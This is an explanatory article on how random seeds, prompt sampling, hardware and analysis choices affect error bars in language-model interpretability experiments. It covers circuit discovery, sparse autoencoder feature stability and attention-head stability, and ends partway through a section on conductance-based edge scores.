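# Seed variance and confidence intervals in interpretability experiments

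## What an interpretability experiment measures and what can vary between runs

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its internal computation. Most such experiments on language models result in a number, such as the share of a behaviour that a few components can produce by themselves. Papers often report this number as a mean over a few random seeds, with a confidence interval. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator and so fixes the random choices of a run. For example, a paper might report that "patching recovers 87% of the behaviour, 95% CI [87%, 87%], 3 seeds".

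How much a reader can conclude from this seemingly very precise finding depends on what the researchers changed between the three runs, which the line omits. The printed interval would look the same whether they trained three language models from scratch and found 87% in each, or ran one analysis three times on one model with one set of prompts. The agreement would be remarkable in the first case but unsurprising in the second, since quite possibly no step of that analysis used the seed.

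### The methods and their random steps

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a score, called a logit, for each token that could come next. To get from input to output, it computes intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer. GPT-2 small, an early model that interpretability researchers still widely use, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which carry information from one token position to another. A model computes its activations from its weights and the input using arithmetic that requires no random numbers.

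Activation patching replaces one of these activations with the activation that the same component produces on a different input, and measures the change in the output. In the notation of Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, slightly simplified, the score of a component e is

S(e, x, x′) = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x)),

where x is a clean prompt, x′ a corrupted version of it, M_e the activation of the component on the prompt in brackets, and Y the output measure. Once someone has settled on a model, a component and a pair of prompts, this score is a fixed quantity. Chance comes in with the choice of prompts.

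A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small for a simple grammatical task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They measured the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. The full model's logit difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 generated sentences. To test the circuit, they switched off the heads outside it by replacing each one's activation with its average over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names, a method called mean ablation. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) report in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the circuit retained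 87% of the full model's logit difference. The 87% in the example line matches this result, but the interval and the three seeds are made up.

Other methods have their own sources of randomness. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few feature directions from a large dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. Training usually starts from random weights for both, so the results can vary with the seed. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model generates text, to push the text towards some quality. Its results can vary with the example texts used to compute the direction and, if the model samples its output, with the random choice of words.

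### What a repetition redraws

Each repetition of an experiment redraws some sources of variation and keeps the rest fixed. It counts as a replicate for a given source only if it redraws that source.

The most thorough way to repeat an experiment is to retrain the language model. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) did this in *PolyPythias* for five sizes of the Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, adding nine training runs to the existing one at each size. Each new seed changed the initial weights and the composition of the training batches, while the text corpus, code and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) stayed the same. Retraining changes everything inside the network, so the third head of layer 5 in one run has no particular relation to the third head of layer 5 in another. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues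 (2026) therefore matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of every other run, comparing their attention patterns on a fixed set of 100 prompts. In one eight-layer architecture, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 but only about 0.70 in layer 5. A claim about a particular middle-layer head may therefore not hold in a second training run, even where a claim about the first layer would.

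Retraining only the tool takes far less compute than retraining the language model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia 160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the SAE's initial weights. Only 42% of the features in one had a close counterpart in the other. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the SAE's loss function, which has many local minima, so training can settle in a different one from each starting point. The seed should matter much less for a linear probe with a convex loss, which does not have this problem. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 activations and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average.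 This figure is higher partly because they compared features by their decoder directions alone, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to agree. Their SAEs were also smaller, and smaller SAEs tend to overlap more.

Two papers can both report "3 seeds" but vary different parts of the experiment, because the seed does not control the same things in every paper. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed determines both the SAE's initial weights and the text samples used for training and evaluation.

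Results can also vary with the prompts. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. A fresh sample changes the fillings but not the model, the circuit or the templates, so a thousand new sentences would still have only 15 forms. Item variance is how much a result varies across the prompts it averages over, and it can be large in patching experiments. When Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching scores for the connections in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was often close to half its mean.

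Some experiments score text that the model generates. If the text is generated by random sampling, the model draws each token from its probability distribution, and the seed controls the draws. A new sampling seed can therefore change the text even when the weights and prompt stay the same. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the token with the highest logit, so the sampling seed has no effect. It also has no effect on a patching score computed directly from the logits.

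Greedy decoding can still give different text on different machines. Computers round the result of every addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and that order can change with the type of graphics processor (GPU), the number of GPUs and the number of prompts in a batch. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran the same models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of these settings. For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations in BF16, a common 16-bit number format, and zero in the 32-bit format FP32. The number format alone can also change the output. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, kept the hardware fixed and got bit-identical output from repeated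 runs within one format, but switching between BF16 and FP16, another 16-bit format, changed the text for 49 to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the benchmark. Someone who queries a model over a network does not control the batch. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab that says such services give varying answers mainly because the load on the server changes, which changes the batch size.

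These figures are for long generated texts, where one changed token can change everything after it. A patching score from a single pass through the model doesn't accumulate changes this way, so rounding probably affects it much less.

Analysis choices are decisions for which the researcher had other defensible options. To see their effect, one keeps the model, the prompts and the proposed circuit fixed and repeats the analysis under a different rule. Running more seeds will not reveal this variation, because it does not come from a random number generator. Miller and colleagues list six such choices for testing a circuit, including whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, what value to substitute for the original activation, and which token positions to ablate. Researchers also choose whether to take the mean logit difference over all prompts and then form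 the percentage, as Wang and colleagues did, or to form a percentage for each prompt and average those, which gives substantially higher scores for the same circuit. The 87% score comes from one combination of choices. Under others, the score rose above 100%, meaning that the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model does, or fell below zero, meaning that it favoured the wrong name.

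### From repeated numbers to an error bar

Suppose a researcher has a score for each of n prompts, or each of n training runs. The standard deviation describes how far single scores lie from their mean:

s = √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ).

The standard error describes how far the mean would typically move if the researcher drew n new units and averaged again. For independent units, it is s/√n.

If 100 prompts have a mean recovery of 87% and a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the standard error is 20/√100 = 2 points. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean, from 83.1% to 90.9%. A bar of one standard deviation either side runs from 67% to 107%, about five times as wide. This wider bar shows how much prompts differ, and it would stay about as wide with 10,000 prompts. The confidence interval shows how precisely the researcher knows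 the average, and with 10,000 prompts it would shrink to 87% plus or minus 0.4 points. (With very few values, the multiplier has to be much larger than 1.96, and for three values the 95% interval is wider than the standard deviation bar.) If a bar is unlabelled, readers cannot tell which of the two it is. Van der Wal and colleagues label the shaded bands around their probe results as standard deviations across seeds, so the bands show how much training runs differ.

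A confidence interval is a range from a procedure designed to contain the true value in a stated share of repeated studies. Its coverage is the share in which it actually contains that value, which can differ from the stated share. If the 100 prompts above were ten sentences in ten trivial variations each, they would not be 100 independent units. Using n = 100 would make the interval too narrow, and a nominal 95% procedure would miss the true value far more often than one time in twenty. The n in the formula has to count sampling units, which are the prompts, training runs or models that the researcher draws independently from a population.

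Some results, such as circuits, which are sets of connections, have no simple formula for their standard error. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by redrawing the observed units with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others drop out, and recomputing the result each time. Méloux and colleagues resampled their prompts 100 times and searched for a new circuit on each resampled set. They compared pairs of circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the size of two sets' overlap divided by the size of their union. A bootstrap over prompts does not measure how results would vary if the model were retrained, because all 100 repetitions use the same trained model.

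### What should the error bar measure?

The definition of a confidence interval refers to repeated studies but does not specify what stays the same between them and what varies. This is easier to decide for decoding and hardware, which are part of the measuring apparatus in most interpretability work. A researcher can often remove their influence by decoding greedily or reading the logits directly, and by computing in FP32 on one machine. For the other sources of variation, there are three answers, each with a good argument for it.

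One view is that the error bar should measure variation over new training runs. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats a trained model as one "model instance", with a given architecture, initial parameters and training data, and asks what we can infer about other instances from a mechanism found in one. If the claim is about models of a certain kind, a single trained model is a sample of one, no matter how many prompts it is tested on. If the claim is about what an SAE finds, the SAE's training runs are the ones to repeat.

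Another answer is new prompts. Much interpretability work is about one model, perhaps one already in use, so the training run is part of the subject. The researcher sampled the inputs, and the error bar should show how the result would change with other inputs from the same task.

The third answer is new analysis choices. On this view, both of the other answers can give a narrow error bar around a number that a different, equally reasonable ablation would have moved by tens of points. But nobody has defined a population of reasonable analyses to sample from, so it is less clear what "95%" would mean for a bar that covers analysis choices. One bar can cover more than one source of variation, since the variances of independent sources add, but only if the researcher varied each source across repeated runs.

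## The case for repeating training with new seeds

When researchers work out how GPT-2 small picks the right name in a sentence, they usually hope to learn something about language models in general. If OpenAI had trained the same architecture on the same text with another seed, it would probably have got different weights with about the same performance. A claim about language models in general can therefore be seen as a claim about what training tends to produce, which makes one trained network a single observation.

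Suppose a circuit's recovery has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across prompts, and its average over all prompts has a standard deviation of 10 points across training runs. If a researcher tests n prompts on a single network to estimate the average recovery across training runs, the standard error is √(10² + 20²/n). That is 10.2 points with 100 prompts and still 10.0 with 100,000. The usual formula includes only the variation across prompts, so it would give a standard error of 0.06 points with 100,000 prompts, and the researcher could not estimate the missing variation across runs from one network's data. Five training runs with 100 fresh prompts each would reduce the standard error to 4.6 points.

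### What could carry over to another network

Before retraining, researchers have to decide what they expect to find again. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a paper that reports two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia 14M, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. The head numbers don't identify matching heads in a second training run, because all the heads in a layer add their outputs to the same running total, and swapping any two of them, weights included, wouldn't change what the network computes. The researcher needs a looser version of the finding that could generalise.

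Trott lists five things that circuits in two networks might have in common. They might perform the same function, appear at the same point in training, sit at a similar depth, connect to other components in the same way, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights. Probably only the first is necessary to call two circuits the same. The others can hold or fail independently, and researchers need several training runs to find out which ones hold.

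Some interpretability work does not aim to generalise. A safety team that examines one deployed model for a dangerous mechanism has to be right about that model, however a model from another seed would have turned out. Trott accepts that research describing only single cases need not generalise, but argues that most of the field wants more than that. He quotes Olah and colleagues, who wrote in *Zoom In* (2020) that if circuits were mostly not shared between models, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". Companies keep replacing their models, so a safety team that learns nothing transferable has to start again each time.

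Software may eventually make it easy to find the circuits in any new model, so that nobody needs to extrapolate from an old one. Someone would still have to test the software on many models, because the safety team would be relying on it to work on a model nobody has examined before. Trott replies that researchers would also still want a theory of which models resemble each other, which is true but doesn't help the safety team much.

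### Attention heads in 1,210 networks

Bali and colleagues measured how consistently individual attention heads reappear when a model is retrained. They trained small GPT-style models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and 8 or 16 heads per layer, with and without the feed-forward blocks that normally follow attention, and with two different optimisers. They trained each of these 24 configurations 50 times. They also trained GPT-2 small five times with each optimiser, for a total of 1,210 networks.

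A head's attention pattern on a prompt is a table of how much weight each token gives to itself and to each earlier token. To compare a head h in one run with a candidate h′ in another, they flattened the two tables into vectors and took the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They averaged this over 100 prompts to get s̄(h, h′), kept the best candidate from the same layer, and averaged the best scores over the other N − 1 runs:

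S(h) = (1/(N − 1)) Σ max s̄(h, h′).

In one eight-layer model, the average stability score fell from 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the last layer. The least stable layer in the 8- and 12-layer configurations was generally between 40% and 80% of the way through the model, and the gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Letting a head match with heads in any layer of the other run raised the scores slightly but didn't change the pattern.

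Even two unrelated heads score above zero, because attention weights are never negative and the first token can only attend to itself. Taking the best of 8 or 16 candidates raises the score further, so 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the heads reappeared. Some of the stability of the outer layers may also just be redundancy. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early and late layers resemble their neighbours in the same layer, while those in the middle are more distinctive. A head with several near-copies in its own network will easily match a head in another one.

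Even so, the middle layers are a problem for general claims about particular heads, especially if the unstable heads are important to the model. To check whether they are, Bali and colleagues switched off one head at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The correlation between a head's stability and its importance tended to be negative across layers, and they conclude that unstable heads matter more in the later layers. The evidence for this is weak, because the correlations were small and noisy, and each was calculated from the 8 to 16 heads of a single layer.

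Variation between training runs also depends on details that might seem irrelevant. Changing the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, which shrinks the weights differently during training, made heads clearly more stable in the 8- and 12-layer models, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. When Bali and colleagues cut the same 20 prompts to lengths between 5 and 50 tokens, heads were much less stable on the longer versions. So there is no single between-seed variance for attention heads in small language models that other researchers could add to their own error bars.

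Bali and colleagues found that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more stable than the heads that feed into it. They had to use a different similarity measure for it, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. Still, this stability would help explain why runs with different heads make similar predictions. It also suggests that claims about what information is present at a given layer may generalise better than claims about which head put it there.

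### A mechanism with a consistent timetable

Trott looked at one very simple mechanism, the 1-back head, which attends from each token to the one just before it. He used nine training runs for each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and examined each run at 16 points during training. The text came from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For a sentence of n tokens, the score of head h is the average attention paid to the previous token,

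R_h = (1/(n − 1)) Σ A_h(i, i − 1), for i from 2 to n,

where A_h(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j. For each run he then followed the highest score of any head. This avoids the matching problem altogether, because it doesn't matter which head has the highest score.

The timing was very consistent. In all four sizes, 1-back attention emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the runs together accounted for 95% of the variance. The larger models started slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The training curves of two runs of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, and those of two runs of different sizes 0.95. (Correlation is a lenient measure here, since any two curves that start low and climb at around the same time will correlate strongly. The shared starting point is better evidence.)

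The location of the 1-back heads was less consistent than their timing. In Pythia 14M, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and in layer 4 in others, and across model sizes they tended only loosely towards the middle layers. Someone who had studied a single run could not have known that only the timing would hold up in other runs.

Trott chose 1-back heads because they are simple and almost certain to appear, so this is close to the easiest possible test. A more complicated circuit could well vary more. He also measured only where the heads attend and did not switch them off to see whether the models rely on them.

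### Features in sparse autoencoders

The case for new seeds is stronger for SAEs, because an SAE is the researcher's tool and not part of the model under study. Studying a single deployed model therefore doesn't justify training only one SAE. If an SAE trained from another seed would divide the same activations differently, then a claim about "the features of this model" is partly a claim about one SAE.

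The 42% overlap that Paulo and Belrose found for Pythia 160M comes from a strict matching procedure. An SAE's features have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder directions, which determine when each feature is active, and once on the decoder directions, which determine what it contributes to the reconstruction. Two features counted as shared only if both runs matched them and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

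Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs, for nine in all. About 35% of the features in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Many of these features had automatic explanations that predicted their activity well. When they compared just two of the SAEs, they found that the first had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with no close counterpart in the second. A researcher who fails to find a feature in one SAE therefore cannot conclude that the model has nothing of the kind. This is a problem for safety teams looking for signs of deception, for example.

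Other researchers have since argued for a less pessimistic view, in part because the overlap depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose had used TopK SAEs, which keep only the k most active features for each token, and noted that the older ReLU type with an L1 penalty gave more overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues measured this difference on GPT-2. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. In their TopK SAEs, 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable. In ReLU SAEs with about the same number of active features, 81% were stable and only 0.3% unstable, but the reconstruction was worse, capturing 83% of the variance in the activations instead of 89%.

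Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) also argue in *Position* that high consistency is attainable, but they recommend TopK SAEs, for which they report a consistency of 0.80 on language model activations. This is the average cosine similarity between paired features, so it can't be compared directly with the 42%. If 60% of the pairs matched perfectly and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, and reading it as the share of matched features would overstate that share by 20 percentage points.

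Song and colleagues prefer TopK partly because of a test on synthetic data with 16 known features, where TopK SAEs recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97, against 0.63 for standard SAEs. However, they gave the SAE the right number of features and the right k, which nobody knows for a real language model. I would therefore put more weight on the GPT-2 comparison, although it covers only one layer of one small model.

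The second reply is that features that don't reappear matter less. When Gerasimov and colleagues removed unstable features from the reconstruction, both the reconstruction and the predictions the model made from it got only slightly worse. Removing a quarter as many stable features did much more damage. The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation or word fragments.

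Unstable features also seem to vary in an orderly way. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one SAE occupy roughly the same region of activation space as those of another, though the individual directions differ. Different pairs of axes can describe the same plane equally well. To test whether this could cause the instability, the researchers built artificial data with 100 true features and placed 20 of them in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, while features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. The researchers caution that this may not explain every unstable feature in a real model. More training helped only up to a point, as about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

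A claim about one named feature needs several new seeds, though few may be enough for a claim about a region of activation space. Retraining can also expose a failure that other checks miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, the features' automatic explanations could still get high scores, but most of the features did not reappear under a new seed.

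### One steady metric and one unsteady one

Researchers who do retrain often check only the headline metric, but other results can vary even when that metric is stable. In SAEs, reconstruction quality stabilizes long before the features do. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction quality was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens, although only 2% of the features matched. At 50 million tokens, 29% matched. These percentages don't measure seed variance, because the experiment varied the amount of data rather than the seed alone, but they do show that SAEs with similar reconstruction quality can have very different features.

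*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) describes a case in which only the training run changed. The researchers trained transformers with 25 million parameters to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from the earlier moves. They then flipped one piece on the board and tried to change the model's activations so that its predictions would fit the altered position. In one method, they trained a small network to compute activations from a board and overwrote the model's activations at one layer with its output.

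They scored each edit in two ways. The Edit Index looks only at the squares where the flipped piece changes which moves are legal. If d₀ is the distance of the new prediction from the correct answer for the original board, and d₁ its distance from the correct answer for the altered board, then

Edit Index = (d₀ − d₁)/(d₀ + d₁).

The score runs from −1, for a prediction that still fits the original board, to +1, for one that fits the altered board. Edit Fidelity, which is calculated over the whole output, is the proportion by which the edit reduces the total prediction error for the altered board, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means a perfect prediction.

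In a variant of Othello with looser rules for placing pieces, networks trained from three seeds had an Edit Index of 0.62 ± 0.03, where the second number is the standard deviation. An index of 0.62 means the prediction is about four times closer to the altered board than to the original. The edits worked about equally well on the relevant squares in all three networks, but Edit Fidelity, the share of the overall error removed, ranged from 0.40 to 0.59. A paper that reported only the Edit Index would not show this variation.

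All three networks passed the thresholds that Brodjian and colleagues had set for a successful edit, so the seed affected how well the method worked but not whether it worked. This edit was also an exception, since most of their successful edits varied little between seeds on both metrics. The networks model a board game, so we can learn little about language models from the size of the spread. The example shows only that researchers have to check each metric separately.

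Another editing method in the same study pushes activations along directions taken from a linear probe. When Brodjian and colleagues refitted the probe with six to ten seeds on a fixed model, the Edit Index moved by at most 0.016 in the cases they checked. When they retrained the model itself, the standard deviation for this method was about 0.2 in two of the Othello variants. Most of that variation arose because their procedure picked different settings, such as the layer to edit, for different seeds, but with the settings held fixed the standard deviation was still 0.05 to 0.07. Error bars based only on refitting the probe would therefore have been several times too small for a claim about what training produces.

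### Who can afford to retrain

The obvious objection to repeating training is cost. No developer will train a frontier model five times to give an interpretability paper a better error bar, and outside researchers could not train one even once. Developers also rarely release more than one seed. Trott replies that a question does not become less important because it is hard to investigate. That is fair, but a researcher who has only one large model still has no estimate of seed variance to report.

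For smaller models, other researchers have already done the repeated training. PolyPythias has ten runs at each of five sizes. Bali and colleagues have released the weights of all their networks. They also mention several older collections, including MultiBERTs, which has repeated runs of the language model BERT, and the Parc models, which have six seeds in each of three architecture families. Trott ran his whole analysis of 36 Pythia training runs on a laptop. If a mechanism exists in models of this size, cost is no longer a strong reason to study it in only one seed.

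A researcher could then study a mechanism in one large model and use a public suite to check how much its small-scale version varies between seeds. But nobody knows how this variation changes with scale, and the available evidence is mixed. Bali and colleagues found that the middle layers diverge more in deeper models, and Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger SAEs. In Trott's data, however, the larger Pythia models were more alike in their timing than the smaller ones. All of this evidence comes from models that are tiny by current standards, and they lack much of the behaviour that makes people want to examine large models.

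A suite also represents a narrower population than language models in general, because its runs share an architecture and a training corpus. An error bar over the ten runs of Pythia 160M covers the variation from training that model again with new seeds. It doesn't cover the differences between Pythia and a model that another laboratory trained on other text, which may well be larger.

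## The case for resampling the prompts

A researcher making a claim about one trained network can ignore other training runs. With the weights, method and hardware fixed, a given prompt always gets the same patching score, so the only source of chance variation is the choice of prompts. An error bar meant to describe that variation must therefore come from resampling the prompts. Rerunning the experiment with a new seed helps only if the seed selects new prompts.

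### Test questions as the sample

The simplest case is an accuracy score. In *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested USteer, a steering method that shifts the activations at each step of generation in the direction that makes the model more confident of its next token. They compared it with ordinary decoding and three other methods on four sets of reasoning questions. Their main results use greedy decoding, so running the test again would have given the same answers, and they therefore bootstrapped the questions.

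USteer raised a small Llama model's accuracy on 1,221 commonsense questions from 50.9% to 54.1%, but each figure had a 95% interval of about ±2.8 points. Accuracy on 229 yes/no questions rose from 58.5% to 63.3%, with intervals of more than ±6 points. Liu and colleagues concluded that the intervals were too wide to separate the methods. But USteer beat ordinary decoding in all eight combinations of two models and four question sets, which is some evidence that it helps.

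They also tested USteer with random sampling, using five seeds. At a low sampling temperature, ordinary decoding scored 50.4 ± 0.5% on the commonsense questions and USteer scored 53.6 ± 0.4%. These intervals are about six times narrower than the bootstrap ones because the seeds changed only the random choice of words, and the model answered the same 1,221 questions every time. The intervals are therefore good evidence that USteer helps on those questions, but very little evidence of how it would do on others.

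However, checking whether two intervals overlap is too strict a test when both methods answer the same questions. A hard question tends to lower both scores, so the difference between them can vary less than either score. It would be better to bootstrap the difference. With USteer, the model got 660 of the commonsense questions right, against 622 without it. The uncertainty in that gain depends on how often exactly one of the two methods was right, which can't be worked out from the accuracies alone. If it happened on 10% of the questions, the gain would be 3.1 ± 1.8 points, which is clearly above zero. At 40%, it would be 3.1 ± 3.5 points, and the data would be compatible with no gain.

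### From patching scores to a circuit

Accuracy is an average, so its uncertainty is easy to compute. Finding a circuit takes a longer procedure, which Méloux and colleagues argue researchers should treat like any other statistical estimation.

It starts with the patching score S(e, x, x′) for one connection, or edge, e and one pair of a clean and a corrupted prompt. Researchers usually want to know how important the edge is for the task in general, which is the average score over all the prompt pairs that the task could produce:

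μ_e = E[S(e, x, x′)].

Researchers cannot compute this average, so they estimate it with the mean over the pairs in their dataset. They then apply a selection rule, such as keeping the edges with the largest mean scores, and the selected edges make up the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues reran this whole procedure on each of their 100 bootstrap datasets. Repeating only the last step would have missed much of the uncertainty. If a researcher finds a circuit once and then bootstraps the prompts used to test it, the interval measures how well that circuit would do on other prompts, but not whether other prompts would have led to a different circuit.

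An exact patching score takes two passes through the model, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 possible edges, so scoring every edge on a single pair takes about 65,000 passes. Méloux and colleagues did this for two tasks and found that the standard deviation of the exact scores was often close to half the mean. Most researchers instead use an approximation called edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores all edges in three passes. EAP multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activation. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

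An edge's average score can be reliable even when its scores vary widely across prompts. If the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 prompts give a standard error of only 5% of the mean. But even an error that small can change which edges are selected when their scores are similar. Suppose two edges have true averages of 1.00 and 0.95, and there is room for only one of them. With 100 prompts, and assuming independent errors, the weaker edge will have the higher estimated average about 23% of the time. If the standard deviation is 1.5 times the mean, as it could be with EAP, this rises to 40%. A circuit with many edges near the cutoff can therefore change from sample to sample even if the researcher has estimated every average fairly well.

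### How much the circuits overlap

The Jaccard index of two circuits is usually lower than the share of edges they have in common. If each circuit has 20 edges and they share 16, each has 80% of its edges in common with the other, but the index is 16/24 = 0.67 because there are 24 different edges in total. To reach 0.8, the circuits would have to share 18 of their 20 edges.

The researchers tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one of them trained to follow instructions, on three tasks. In the first, from Wang and colleagues, the model has to continue the text with the right name. In the second, it has to complete a phrase like "from the year 1345 to the year 13" with a later year, and in the third, it has to choose a singular or plural verb. The researchers found the circuits with EAP-IG, a version of EAP that averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted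 and the clean input.

Besides the bootstrap, they tried generating new datasets and paraphrasing the prompts. The table shows the average overlap they published for each approach. They did not paraphrase the verb task, so the table also shows averages without it, calculated from their results for individual models. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

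| How the prompts changed | Mean Jaccard, as published | Mean Jaccard, without the verb task | Circuit error, without the verb task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

The published bootstrap average overstates how stable the circuits are, because it includes a single-edge circuit for the verb task in GPT-2 small. Every resample selected the same edge, so this circuit adds a score of 1.00 to the average.

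The bootstrap gave the least stable circuits, which is odd because a bootstrap is meant to imitate the variation between new datasets of the same size. If the datasets were otherwise alike, the first two rows should be similar. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in the wording than individual edges are to sampling noise, but new datasets have sampling noise too. The circuit errors also differ too much for resampling to be the likely cause. For the name task in the base Llama model, the error was 0.66 with the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. The experiments probably differed in some other way, such as the size or composition of the datasets, so the gap between 0.561 and 0.790 is weak evidence about sampling noise.

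Méloux and colleagues also found that circuits were less stable in the larger models. For the name task, the mean overlap under the bootstrap was 0.67 in GPT-2 small, but 0.39 and 0.34 in the two Llama models. But the Llama circuits gave a different answer from the full model on about two thirds of the prompts, compared with 11% for GPT-2 small. A circuit that reproduces so little of the model's behaviour might well change with the sample, and a better method could find a more stable one.

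They tentatively propose calling a circuit stable only if its mean pairwise Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Papers that don't meet this minimum should add a caveat about the circuit's structure. Only the single-edge circuit in their own bootstrap experiments would have passed.

They also held the data fixed and varied the method's settings, such as the scoring formula and the way of averaging scores. For the name task in the instruction-trained Llama, they computed a median circuit across seven configurations, and the overlap with it (Jaccard index) fell as low as 0.071. This matches two circuits of nine and six edges that share one edge (1/14 = 0.071). In the base model, the lowest overlap was 0.016, between a circuit of 448 edges and a median circuit of seven. The index has this value when the larger circuit contains all seven edges of the smaller one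 (7/448). So a Jaccard index near zero can mean that two methods select different edges, or only that one keeps many more edges than the other.

A further experiment varied the data and the settings together and produced 330 circuits for the year task in GPT-2 small. Of the 464 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only seven appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A bootstrap over prompts with one fixed configuration would show only part of this variation.

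### Different circuits that do the same job

Low overlap is a problem for a paper that claims particular edges carry out the behaviour, but it may matter less for a paper about what the model computes. Méloux and colleagues distinguish noise, which more prompts would reduce, from the possibility that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, in which case even unlimited data would not single one out.

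In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second possibility. They studied a simple copying task, in which the model sees a sequence like A B C D, later sees A B C again, and has to continue with D. They built prompts from tokens of different frequencies, ran a circuit-finding algorithm three times per condition in five Pythia models, and got 75 circuits. The circuits' edges differed between conditions and between repeated runs of the same condition. But edges found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

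To check whether their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and the same tests found that those circuits worked differently. They did not look for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, so the copying circuits could still differ in those ways.

Something similar can happen with steering. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a method that finds a circuit of SAE features from contrasting examples and combines the features into steering vectors. When the researchers redrew the examples, the edges of the two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.58 for one behaviour and 0.77 for another. The steering vectors were much more alike, with cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90, because each vector averages over many features and depends little on any single edge. An interval based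 on edge overlap would greatly overstate the uncertainty of a claim about steering.

Circuits can also be stable down to their edges. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), each of three seeds produced a new set of prompts for finding the circuit, so the runs were true replicates for this purpose. The circuits overlapped by 0.8 to 1.0 in all four models tested.

### A less noisy score

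Some of the instability seems to come from how researchers score the edges. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose a score based on conductance, a measure that follows an activation as the input gradually changes from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. If a_k is the activation at step k of K, and g_k is the gradient of the output measure with respect to it, then the two scores are

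EAP-IG = (a_K − a_0) · (1/K) Σ g_k,

conductance = Σ g_k (a_{k+1} − a_k),

with both sums running from k = 0 to K − 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in the activation by the average gradient. Conductance multiplies the change at each step by the gradient at that step.

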